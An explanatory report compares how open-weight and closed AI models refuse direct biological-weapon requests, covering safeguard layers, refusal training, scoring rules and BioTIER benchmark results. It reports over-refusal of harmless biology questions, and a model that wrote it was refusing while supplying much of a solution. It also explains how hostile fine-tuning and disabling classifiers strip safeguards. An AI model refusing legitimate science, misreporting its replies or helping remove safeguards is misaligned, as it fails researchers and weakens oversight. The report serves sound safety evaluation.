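# Refusal of Direct Biological Misuse Requests in Open-Weight and Closed AI Models

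## Open weights, closed weights and what counts as a refusal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal of biology from their training text. A small part of it could help someone build a weapon, so developers commonly train their models to decline requests for it, and some add further checks around the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls. Whether the two kinds decline the same requests equally often depends on how the user reaches the model and on which replies the tester counts as refusals.

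### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what it produces for any given input. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. The omission matters little for refusals, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model.

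A closed model's weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends text and gets text back through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the scientific evidence, sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can query to full release of weights, data and code. At one of these levels, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train it further on their own examples, without handing over the weights. Such fine-tuning can override a closed model's safeguards too, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

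A user can reach an open-weight model in three ways. The developer may offer it through its own service, with any filters it chooses, which leaves the user in much the same position as with a closed model. Another company may download the weights and sell access to the model, with its own settings and its own filters or none. The user may also run the model on private hardware, where nobody else sees the request. The same weights can therefore have a different refusal rate on each route, so a test result applies only to the route tested.

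Hosted use of open-weight models is common. Hall (2026), in *America’s AI giants want safety controls. China’s open models complicate that*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so for now mostly well-resourced groups can run them privately.

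### The layers that can stop an answer

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) separates model-level safeguards, which change the weights, from system-level safeguards, which act in the software around the model. Four layers matter most for a biological request.

The earliest layer of defence is the training data. A developer can leave out documents on topics such as weaponization, so that the model never learns their content. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, because nobody can later reactivate a capability the model never acquired. However, a user can supply the missing material in the prompt or through a search tool, and a filter broad enough to catch everything dangerous also removes useful science. Filtering also doesn't produce refusals. A model that lacks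 the knowledge may still give a wrong answer, so a test that counts only refusals can miss this layer entirely.

Next, the developer trains the model to refuse by showing it examples of refusals and then reinforcing that behaviour. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge, which is why, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, further fine-tuning can undo the training.

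Classifiers are separate models that screen the user's request, the main model's answer, or both. They can catch what refusal training misses, but they also block some legitimate questions. A developer can publish a classifier together with the weights, but no one has to use it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Classifiers still have some value after release because a conscientious host can run them and a careless user may leave them on.

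Account checks apply to the person asking. The provider may verify a user's identity, watch for suspicious patterns across conversations, and close accounts. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that biology needs account checks more than other fields do because nobody can yet reliably predict biological function, so content screening will miss novel threats. It proposes instead that research institutions vouch for their own scientists.

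Of these four, data filtering and refusal training still have an effect after the weights are released. (Tse and colleagues say in one passage that only safety training still applies after release, but their account of data filtering implies that filtering does too.) Classifiers can be released with the weights, but using them is optional, and the developer's account checks don't apply to downloaded copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. Hosts and download platforms can do some of it, but nobody does it for copies run on private hardware.

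### Why biology, and what makes a request direct

Developers and governments single out biology mainly because the worst case is so severe and defence is so slow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, wrote in July 2026 that he worried capable models might speed up the creation of pandemic-level viruses, while defending against them would take years. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the biosecurity group SecureBio argues that laboratory troubleshooting and similar tasks used to require years of experience, so few people could misuse them, and that models are lowering that barrier.

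It is less clear how far the barrier has fallen. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a set of test prompts for measuring biological refusals, cites a randomized trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. The trial had limited statistical power because most participants in both groups failed to finish the full workflow, and there were signs of benefit on some individual steps. Models have also improved a good deal since then.

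Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves protection and harm, so refusing everything near the subject would be a poor solution. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives the example of methods for making vaccines, which also apply to making dangerous viruses. Marshall and colleagues accordingly sort their prompts into content that a model should refuse to the general public, content it should give only to verified researchers, and content it should always give. The researchers-only group is particularly difficult for open weights. A closed provider can check credentials and answer a virologist while refusing a stranger, but a model on private hardware cannot verify anyone, so its developer has to choose one behaviour for both.

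A direct request asks plainly for the harmful content. A disguised request seeks the same content but hides its purpose or hazard inside an ordinary-looking task, so the model's difficulty is recognizing the danger. A jailbreak is text designed to defeat the model's refusal training. Resistance to one of these is a fairly poor predictor of resistance to another. Direct requests are worth measuring separately because a low refusal rate means that an attacker needs no skill, although a high rate is only weak evidence of safety against a skilled attacker.

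Actual test sets don't fit these definitions exactly. The *BioTIER* prompts range from explicit requests to indirect ones set in research scenarios, although the testers sent each as a single message and used no jailbreaks.

### Four meanings of "comparable"

Suppose someone says that open-weight and closed models refuse dangerous biological requests comparably. That could mean any of the following:

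- Equal refusal rates as deployed. Users who send the same requests through the normal access paths get refusals equally often, whether the model or a filter produces them.
- Equal model-level refusal. The models decline equally often with all outside filters off, so the training has had a similar effect.
- Equal discrimination. The gap between the refusal rate on dangerous requests and the rate on harmless ones is the same size for both models.
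- Equal persistence. Refusals hold up equally well once the weights are public and other people can retrain them.

In a hypothetical test, Model A is closed and runs behind a classifier. Model B is open-weight, and the tester accesses it through a host with no filters. Each model gets 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones.

| | Model A (closed) | Model B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, as deployed | 90 | 90 |
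| Dangerous requests refused, filters off | 60 | 90 |
| Harmless requests refused, as deployed | 5 | 40 |
| Discrimination, as deployed | 85 points | 50 points |
| Dangerous requests refused after hostile retraining | no public copy to retrain | 5 |

A and B are identical as deployed. B's refusal training looks much stronger than A's, but part of that strength is over-refusal, and a biologist would find B close to unusable. B's refusals nearly disappear after hostile retraining. Reporting only the top row would therefore be accurate but would mislead almost every reader.

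Each of the four has its own measurement problem. The as-deployed rate needs a date, because a provider can change its filters overnight. SecureBio saw the rates of several closed models move substantially between test runs. A downloaded copy doesn't change unless its owner changes it. Model-level refusal is hard to establish for closed models, since an outsider usually can't turn off the provider's filters. The API sometimes reports that a filter stopped a request, but the tester still can't see what the model would have written. When LatchBio had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge ordinary research tasks, two-thirds of the refusals came from the provider's filter.

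Discrimination, the refusal rate for dangerous requests minus the rate for harmless ones, doesn't show how often a model refuses overall. A model that refuses 60% of dangerous requests and no harmless ones scores 60 points, and so does one that refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 35% of harmless ones. These models behave very differently, so it is better to report both rates alongside the difference.

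Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them burdensome. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident. A closed model avoids most of these problems as long as its developer keeps the weights secure and doesn't offer loosely supervised fine-tuning. This advantage comes from the developer's control of the weights and doesn't necessarily reflect better training.

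### How testers score a reply

Many replies to dangerous requests are neither outright refusals nor full compliance. In hedged compliance, the model warns of the danger and then supplies some or all of the content. Some replies stay on topic but give only generalities. A filter may also block the exchange, or the reply may be empty.

Marshall and colleagues publish an unusually complete rule for these cases. A reply counts as a refusal if the API reports a refusal or a filter block. For any other reply that contains text, three language models acting as graders vote on whether it includes the specific content the user requested. A generic answer therefore counts as a refusal, but a substantive answer with warnings does not. For an empty reply, the graders apply the same test to the model's written reasoning, if the provider reveals it. If there is no readable reasoning either, the reply counts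 as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the replies they judged.

Other rules are defensible, and the choice can move a result a long way. Take 100 invented replies to dangerous requests: 50 outright refusals, 20 cases of hedged compliance, 15 of full compliance, 10 filter blocks and 5 empty replies with no visible reasoning. The *BioTIER* rule gives a refusal rate of 65%. A tester who accepts a clear warning as a refusal gets 85%. One who wants the model's own behaviour, and so drops the blocked and empty replies, gets 50 out of 85, or 59%. (Even that isn't a proper model-level figure, because the filter has probably removed the most blatant requests, which the model might well have refused unaided.)

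Counting filter blocks as refusals raises the refusal scores of models that sit behind filters, most of which are closed. This makes sense when comparing what users encounter in practice, but not when comparing the models' training. Empty replies are also hard to classify, because a technical fault or reaching the length limit can look the same as a silent refusal.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure the quality of an answer. Marshall and colleagues state that their score records whether the requested substance appears, not whether it is accurate, complete or practically useful. A weak model that confidently gives nonsense therefore scores as badly as a strong one that gives working instructions. This matters when the open-weight models in a comparison are older or smaller than the closed ones.

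Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Marshall and colleagues run each prompt ten times and report the average. An average refusal rate of 90% could mean that the model always answers one prompt in ten and never answers the rest, or that it has a 10% chance of answering each prompt on any run. In the second case, if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one answer in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, for every prompt.

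## How developers train models to refuse biological requests

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a developer can do it the same way whether or not it later publishes them. If open-weight and closed models differ in how often they refuse biological requests, the cause could be differences in the kind or amount of training, or filters separate from training. Developers' documents are the best evidence for identifying the cause, though they vary a lot in detail.

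### What developers' documents can establish

Most of what outsiders know about refusal training comes from the technical reports that developers publish when they release a model, and from the shorter "system cards" or "model cards" that describe its training, tests and known risks. A specific statement in these documents, such as a ratio of harmless to harmful training examples, is good evidence that the developer took the step described, because the developer knows what it did and has some reason not to publish a claim that its own staff could contradict.

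A developer's account of a training step is weaker evidence that the step worked than that it was taken. To show that it worked, the developer would have to train the same model with and without the step and publish both results. Developers rarely do this. The developer also chooses the tests and usually writes the policy that defines a correct refusal. Outsiders can at least download an open-weight model and run their own tests on the model alone.

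When a developer doesn't mention a biological safeguard, the reason is hard to determine. The safeguard may not exist, the system card may be short, or a description might help attackers. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), which covers the closed model behind the Meta AI assistant, Meta states that it is not listing every safeguard it uses. Developers can also change these documents after release. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has entries on three days in its first month, including a correction to health-test scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation.

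Marshall and colleagues offer the *BioTIER* prompts to developers for testing before release, so a developer could keep adjusting a model until it passes. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but the possibility makes a developer's own *BioTIER* score somewhat less informative than a score on prompts the developer has never had.

### Beam: what the data filters removed

The best-documented open-weight case is Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active at any one time, and was initially trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

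The company describes its filtering as a way to reduce harmful content. The targets it names are duplicate text (which raises the risk that a model memorizes passages), sexual and similarly unsuitable content, and personal information. Biology is not among them. The list may not be complete, but the company adds that future filtering will include detection designed for individual harms, which strongly suggests that Beam's filtering did not include it.

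If anything, the rest of the data pipeline increased the share of technical text in Beam's training. Reflection AI found that the usual quality filters would have discarded 80–88% of the text in its technical web collections, so it built separate filters to keep that material. Science, engineering and mathematics text makes up about 24% of the training mix, and Beam trained on it a little more than twice on average. The company doesn't say how much of this text is biology, but Beam clearly learned a good deal of the subject. It correctly answered 52% of the text-only questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge and on which human experts scored 21.1%.

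Marshall and colleagues designed the highest-risk category in *BioTIER* for both refusal and exclusion from training data, so a definition of what to remove was available. Reflection AI used *BioTIER* to test Beam's refusals but doesn't mention using its categories to filter data. Beam's safety on biological requests therefore depends almost entirely on what came after the initial training.

### Beam: fine-tuning on reasoning about a policy

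After Beam's initial training, Reflection AI trained two specialized versions of the model, which it calls teachers. The agentic teacher focused on coding, science and using software tools, while the alignment teacher focused on conversation, helpfulness and safety. Beam's refusals therefore began in the alignment teacher. A final stage combined the two teachers into the model that the public can download.

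The teacher's first safety lessons followed deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI in which a model learns to reason about safety principles before it answers. Reflection AI's version has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the company's safety policy, which sits in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). It writes several candidate replies, each with its reasoning.
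2. Another model acts as a judge and discards any candidate that complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.
3. A separate model rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it reads as general thinking about safety principles, without reciting the policy.
4. The alignment teacher trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, with the policy deleted from the system prompt.

Deleting the policy means the model has to produce the relevant considerations itself, whereas it could otherwise learn to look up the rule each time. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because whoever runs a downloaded copy writes the system prompt and can leave out the developer's policy.

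Reasoning might also suit a dual-use field like biology better than stock refusals do, because a model trained to consider what an answer would make possible is more likely to distinguish a vaccine question from a weapons question. Reflection AI's account of its safety training doesn't establish this advantage, however, because it doesn't compare the method with fine-tuning on plain refusals.

The examples cover every harm area in the company's policy. They include direct harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, and harmless requests that look dangerous. Reflection AI built the set in rounds. In each round it trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and added those prompts to the next round's data. Some examples are conversations in which the model has already given a bad answer. For these, the company trained only on the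 final reply, so that the model learns to recover.

In the final version, safety examples make up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's fine-tuning data. It is hard to say whether that is a lot without the total number of examples, but it does show that refusal training can be a small part of a developer's overall work.

### Beam: reinforcement learning with a judge

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For safety tasks, Reflection AI used another language model as the scorer. A reply to a harmful request passed if the model refused or "pivoted", meaning that it did not fulfill the request but helped with some other goal, such as prevention. A reply to a harmless request passed only if it answered the request.

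The judge is "context-aware", meaning it gets different information for different tasks. For a single direct request, it receives only the request and the reply. For a longer conversation, it also receives the earlier turns. For a jailbreak, it receives the plain request hidden in the jailbreak, so it can check whether the reply helps with that request. For tasks with software tools, it receives the unsafe action that the model should avoid. Most tasks were single requests, the kind closest to the direct biological requests this report covers.

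The quality of the reward depends on the judge's accuracy. The company compared an automated judge with the majority view of three human annotators on 600 replies from its own safety test, which scores replies in a similar way. The judge matched the majority on 91.5% of them. This is respectable for a task on which the humans often disagreed, but errors at that rate could still teach a model some unintended behaviors.

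The mix contained one harmless task for every five harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would pass 83% of the tasks, and a model that answered everything would pass 17%. The company dropped tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably, which left harder cases and reduced the advantage of blanket refusal. Even so, the mix would probably push a model towards refusing more. A separate reward for helpfulness put some pressure the other way by penalizing unwarranted refusals and answers that held back content. Safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning.

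Another part of the same training makes refusals slightly harder to count. Reflection AI also rewarded the model for declining factual questions that it would otherwise get wrong. If a model trained this way says it doesn't know the answer to a dangerous biological question, a grader that checks only for the requested content will count that as a refusal. I would guess that few of Beam's refusals are like this, given how well it does on biology tests, but the problem applies to any model with this kind of training.

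### Beam: merging the two teachers

The last stage, on-policy distillation, trained a third model, the student, to imitate both teachers. The student started from fine-tuning on both teachers' data. It then wrote replies of its own, and for each reply Reflection AI selected one teacher and compared the two models' predictions at every token. If S(v) is the probability that the student gives to a possible next token v, and T(v) is the teacher's probability, the training reduces

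Σ S(v) · log[S(v) / T(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

This quantity is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, and it is large when the student gives high probability to something the teacher gives very low probability. In an invented example with only two possible openings to a reply, the student complies with probability 0.4 and refuses with probability 0.6, while the safety-trained teacher complies with probability 0.05 and refuses with probability 0.95. The sum is 0.4 · log(8) + 0.6 · log(0.63), or about 0.56. Training lowers it by making the student more likely to refuse. No judge scores the replies at this stage, so the student's refusals depend on the teacher's.

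Reflection AI used the alignment teacher for all safety tasks and the agentic teacher for all science, mathematics and coding tasks. That division is awkward for biology, where a dangerous request can look very much like a science problem. The company checked for what it calls "split-braining", in which the merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on superficial cues in the prompt. Reasoning held up well when the company put hard problems into conversational prompts. However, models sometimes didn't respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment teacher's behavior. The check concerned reasoning and formatting, so it gives a reason to test whether technical phrasing weakens refusals but doesn't show that it does.

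### What each stage did to Beam's refusals

Reflection AI reports how refusals changed from stage to stage. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. They come from the company's general safety test, which covers 15 kinds of harm and in which about half the conversations are adversarial, so they don't measure refusal of direct biological requests specifically.

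The released model refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests in that test and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Working backwards gives approximate rates for the earlier stages, assuming that each change applies to the stage before it and that the test stayed the same:

| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | about 86% | about 83% | about 69 points |
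| After reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% | about 67 points |
| After merging (released model) | 88.9% | 81.5% | about 70 points |

On these figures, discrimination hardly moved. Reinforcement learning made the model more willing to refuse in general, and merging reversed much of that. Neither seems to have made it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of that ability was already there after fine-tuning. (It could still have improved in ways that the test doesn't measure, such as resistance to a particular kind of jailbreak.)

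Reflection AI saw the same pattern across its training runs but doesn't explain it. One plausible reason is that the student started out behaving much like the fine-tuned model and moved only part of the way towards its teacher. A developer that measured refusals only in the safety teacher would have overestimated both how often its released model refuses and how annoying that model is to use.

The size of the teacher made a bigger difference to over-refusal. In an earlier experiment, Reflection AI increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and method the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms on a preliminary version of the test, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. This single, fairly clean comparison suggests that some over-refusal happens because a model is too weak to recognize a harmless request. If so,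 two developers could use the same data and method and get quite different results because one could afford a larger model.

### OpenAI's closed models

OpenAI's training broadly resembles that of Beam, whose fine-tuning method came from OpenAI. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-6 Astra, a closed model released in September 2026, to reason before it answers. The company says this reasoning helps its models follow its written policies and resist attempts to get around them. It also mentions filtering training data to reduce personal information, much as Reflection AI does.

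The training target is slightly different from refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes "safe completions" as the company's newest approach to safety training at the time, used in all the GPT-5 models. The corresponding measure for Astra is whether the model's reply, and any action it takes, avoids content that the policy disallows. Both a refusal and a helpful answer that leaves out the dangerous part meet that standard.

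Tests score partial answers differently, which affects any comparison of refusal rates. Suppose a user asks for a dangerous procedure and the model gives only general background. OpenAI's measure would pass the reply as safe, and *BioTIER* would count it as a refusal. Reflection AI's general safety test would fail it, because that test treats even a vague attempt to answer a harmful request as compliance. Training towards OpenAI's measure leaves room for partial answers, while training towards Reflection AI's rewards an outright refusal or a change of subject. Two models could therefore be equally safe and still have different refusal rates.

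OpenAI also trains against automated attackers, which are models used to find prompts that defeat the main model. Reflection AI takes a similar approach with its rounds of attack and retraining. To check whether Astra could resist new attacks after this training, OpenAI tested it on a fixed set of adversarial prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI ran these tests without its production filters, so the results reflect the model's own resistance to jailbreaks, but they provide little evidence of how it responds to plain requests.

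OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary, covering a broader range of dual-use risks, to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This safeguard would not work in an open-weight model because, although the stricter behaviour is in the weights, someone running a private copy would never send the flag that triggers it.

OpenAI uses classifiers that are separate from the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes biology-specific classifiers that block hazardous requests to the API. OpenAI switched these off for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

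OpenAI also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The study concerns what a hostile user could get from the model after release, so it isn't evidence about how OpenAI trained the model to refuse.

### Meta's open and closed models

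Meta is a useful case because it has recently released both an open-weight model and a closed one. The open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, came out in August 2026 and has 30 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, its closed model.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed versions, lists two training steps relevant to refusals. Safety fine-tuning used selected examples of correct behaviour. Safety reinforcement learning penalized violations of Meta's policy and rewarded helpful replies to legitimate requests. Reflection AI used the same two-sided reward, but Meta's card gives no ratio, judge design or stage-by-stage results, and it lists no training step specific to biology. Glimmer may also have picked up some of Muse Spark's refusals through distillation, as Beam did from its teacher, although the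 card doesn't confirm this.

Meta strongly recommends that anyone deploying Glimmer add their own guardrails. It tested the model for common uses with safeguards that filter prompts and replies, so those results apply to a more protected system than the downloaded weights alone.

Meta describes several layers of protection against chemical and biological misuse of Muse Spark: refusal of sensitive topics, resistance to jailbreaks, measures to deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) lists the same protections for a later version of the model. To test for dangerous capabilities, Meta used a "helpful-only" variant, which is meant to answer everything. The variant still refused fairly often. Meta notes that it contains some safety data that the company could not fully remove, so refusal was evidently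 not just added at the end of training.

It is difficult to judge how well that training works by itself, because Meta measured biological refusals on the deployed assistant, with its other protections running. Those protections could make a large difference. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, Muse Spark alone answered 55.7% correctly. The deployed assistant refused 94.3% of the 87 questions that SecureBio's labels mark for refusal. Meta used a free-response version for the refusal test, which may explain part of the gap, but there isn't enough evidence to credit the 94.3% to refusal training.

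Closed developers differ widely on what a model should refuse. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused only 9.8% of the 87 questions. It refused about three-quarters of the *BioTIER* prompts in Meta's tests, so the low rate probably reflects OpenAI's policy rather than a failure to enforce it. The likely explanation is that OpenAI regards most troubleshooting questions about pathogens as legitimate science, while Meta prefers to block them in a general-purpose assistant.

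### Anthropic and Google

Marshall and colleagues summarize the risk ratings that led Anthropic and Google DeepMind to add safeguards. Anthropic applied protections equivalent to its ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3) to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model might plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known kinds of biological weapons. The company judged that the model did not reach its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro reached a lower alert threshold, and the company took precautions with both models.

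These ratings explain why the companies added protection, but they don't show how the models learned to refuse or how much of the protection is in the weights.

### Weight access or developer effort?

The table sets out what these sources report about each model.

| Developer and model | Weights | Training method | Biology-specific steps | Filters outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, Beam | Open | Fine-tuning on policy-based reasoning, reinforcement learning with a context-aware judge, merging of two teachers | None named; training covers every harm area in the company's policy | None in the safety work it lists |
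| Meta, Muse Glimmer | Open | Safety fine-tuning and safety reinforcement learning | None named in training | Left to whoever deploys the model |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Closed | Safety data in training; full set of safeguards withheld | Refusal policy for hazardous and dual-use biology | Deterrence of persistent misuse, monitoring of users |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Reinforcement learning on reasoning about policies, safe completions, training against automated attackers | Biological prompts in jailbreak tests; stricter dual-use boundary for flagged users | Classifiers |
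| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Outside the summary by Marshall and colleagues | ASL-3-equivalent protections | Not itemized in that summary |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Outside the same summary | Precautionary measures | Not itemized in that summary |

Developers of open-weight and closed models use some of the same core training methods, which work whether or not the developer releases the weights. Reflection AI used a closed-model developer's method to train an open-weight model. Meta's open-weight model and Beam went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded both safety and helpfulness.

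Effort seems to matter more, but it is hard to measure directly because developers don't publish comparable figures for the data, staff time or computing power they devote to refusals. Differences among open-weight models provide better evidence. When Reflection AI ran *BioTIER* on 13 of them, three refused more than 60% of the dangerous prompts, while the other ten each refused less than 36%. Weight access can't explain that difference, since all 13 have public weights. The most likely explanation is developers' choices, including which policy they chose as well as how much work they did.

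Reflection AI, Meta and OpenAI are all American companies, and their practice is a poor guide to how DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba or Z.AI train the Chinese models that many users of open weights prefer. Z.AI co-wrote a risk framework that favours data filtering, but it isn't a record of what the company did. Developers also tend to base biology-specific safeguards on how dangerous they rate the model. Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards and Muse Glimmer as moderate or lower. So when a closed model has more protection than an open-weight one, it may be because the closed model is more capable.

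Weight access matters for safeguards that a provider must enforce, such as Astra's stricter boundary for flagged users. Developers of open-weight models could compensate by keeping dangerous biology out of the training data, but Reflection AI has left that for later models.

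## Direct biological questions put to 52 models (BioTIER)

Developers' own refusal figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own prompts and scoring rule. SecureBio avoided both problems with BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues published in July 2026. They sent the same 542 prompts to 52 models from ten developers and scored every reply the same way. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, while no open-weight model refused half. However, many closed models did as badly as the open-weight ones, so working out how much of the gap is due to weight access takes further analysis.

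### What the prompts ask for

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and SecureBio required reviewers to agree on each one over three rounds. The prompts fall into three groups:

- Catastrophe Avoidance: 249 prompts on the highest-risk topics, which a model should refuse for everyone.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern: 149 prompts, which a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers.
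- Related Biology: 144 prompts, which a model should answer for anyone.

The testers approached every model as an ordinary member of the public, so a model should refuse all 398 prompts in the catastrophic and dual-use groups. Of these, 174 involve a pathogen or toxin on an official control list. The 144 harmless prompts cover 24 topics, with six prompts each. Ten of the topics, such as the diplomatic history of weapons programmes and the rules for laboratory safety, were chosen to border on dangerous ones. The other 14 are ordinary biology, such as immunology and stem cells.

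The prompts vary widely in how obvious their danger is. Some state a harmful aim. Others are long technical problems that only a specialist would recognize as hazardous, and a few of the dual-use prompts are short questions that a virologist might ask in routine work. A model can fail to refuse a dangerous prompt because it complies with harmful requests, because it doesn't detect the hazard, or because its developer considers the question legitimate.

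A model that refused every catastrophic prompt and answered every dual-use one would score 63% (249 of 398), and some developers might consider that a sensible policy. That policy can't explain the open-weight results, though. The best open-weight model refused 47.1% of the prompts, or about 187. Even if all of those refusals were on catastrophic prompts, the model still answered about a quarter of that group.

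The harmless prompts are also generally shorter, less inventive and more conceptual than the dangerous ones. Marshall and colleagues attribute this mostly to the many conceptual questions they included on topics near the boundary. A model that refused long, practical laboratory questions more often, whether or not they were dangerous, would get some credit for distinguishing dangerous prompts from harmless ones, although the set includes some detailed, practical prompts on harmless techniques.

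### How the testers ran the models

Marshall and colleagues ran the main tests between April 6 and June 24, 2026. Each model received one prompt at a time, without tools or worked examples, and answered in its own words. They used each model's highest public reasoning setting, or a generous reasoning budget, and ran every prompt ten times.

The three language models that graded the replies (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were also among the 52 tested, and each refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. Recognizing an answer is a different task from declining to give one, so their refusal rates don't make them bad graders. Marshall and colleagues report that the three agreed with human graders about as often as they agreed with each other.

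Judging a reply's content is better than looking for an apology. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on protein-design tasks before its release, the model sometimes wrote that it was refusing and then supplied much of the solution. A grader that looked only for the stated refusal would have recorded these replies as refusals.

SecureBio counted provider blocks as refusals, which made GPT-5.5 hard to compare with its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused fewer dangerous prompts, but OpenAI had turned off that version's biological filters for the test, while GPT-5.4's score included blocks by filters. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about which model would refuse more in deployment.

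### Results on the dangerous prompts

Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest rates, the open-weight models that refused most often, and some closed models that refused about as often or less often.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | 94.9% |
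| Grok 4.20 | xAI | Closed | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | OpenAI | Closed | 59.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | Open | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | Closed | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Closed | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 41.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | OpenAI | Open | 37.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.AI | Open | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | Closed | 28.1% |
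| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Google | Closed | about 9–12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open | 5.6% |

Eight models refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts, and all eight were Anthropic's. Below them came a fairly smooth slope, with no clear break between models that had strong safeguards and models that didn't. OpenAI's larger reasoning models and xAI's two Grok models were mostly between 65% and 80%. (Meta's separate run of GPT-5.4 gave about three-quarters, close to the 73.3% that Marshall and colleagues found, which is some reassurance that the test is repeatable.)

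Small differences in this table mean very little. If the 398 prompts are treated as a sample of all the dangerous questions someone might ask, a score near 50% has a margin of error of up to about 5 points either way. Running each prompt more times would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts. Given this margin, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5 mini tied, but both clearly refused less than GPT-5.

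The models mostly agreed on which prompts were the worst. A cautious model usually refused nearly everything a less cautious one did, plus more, so combining several models adds little to what the most permissive one already answers. Marshall and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the models' patterns of refusal differ. The overall frequency of refusal accounted for 61% of the variation. Another 10% was related to how practical or conceptual the prompts were. Anthropic's models tended to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, while recent OpenAI and Google models refused mostly practical ones.

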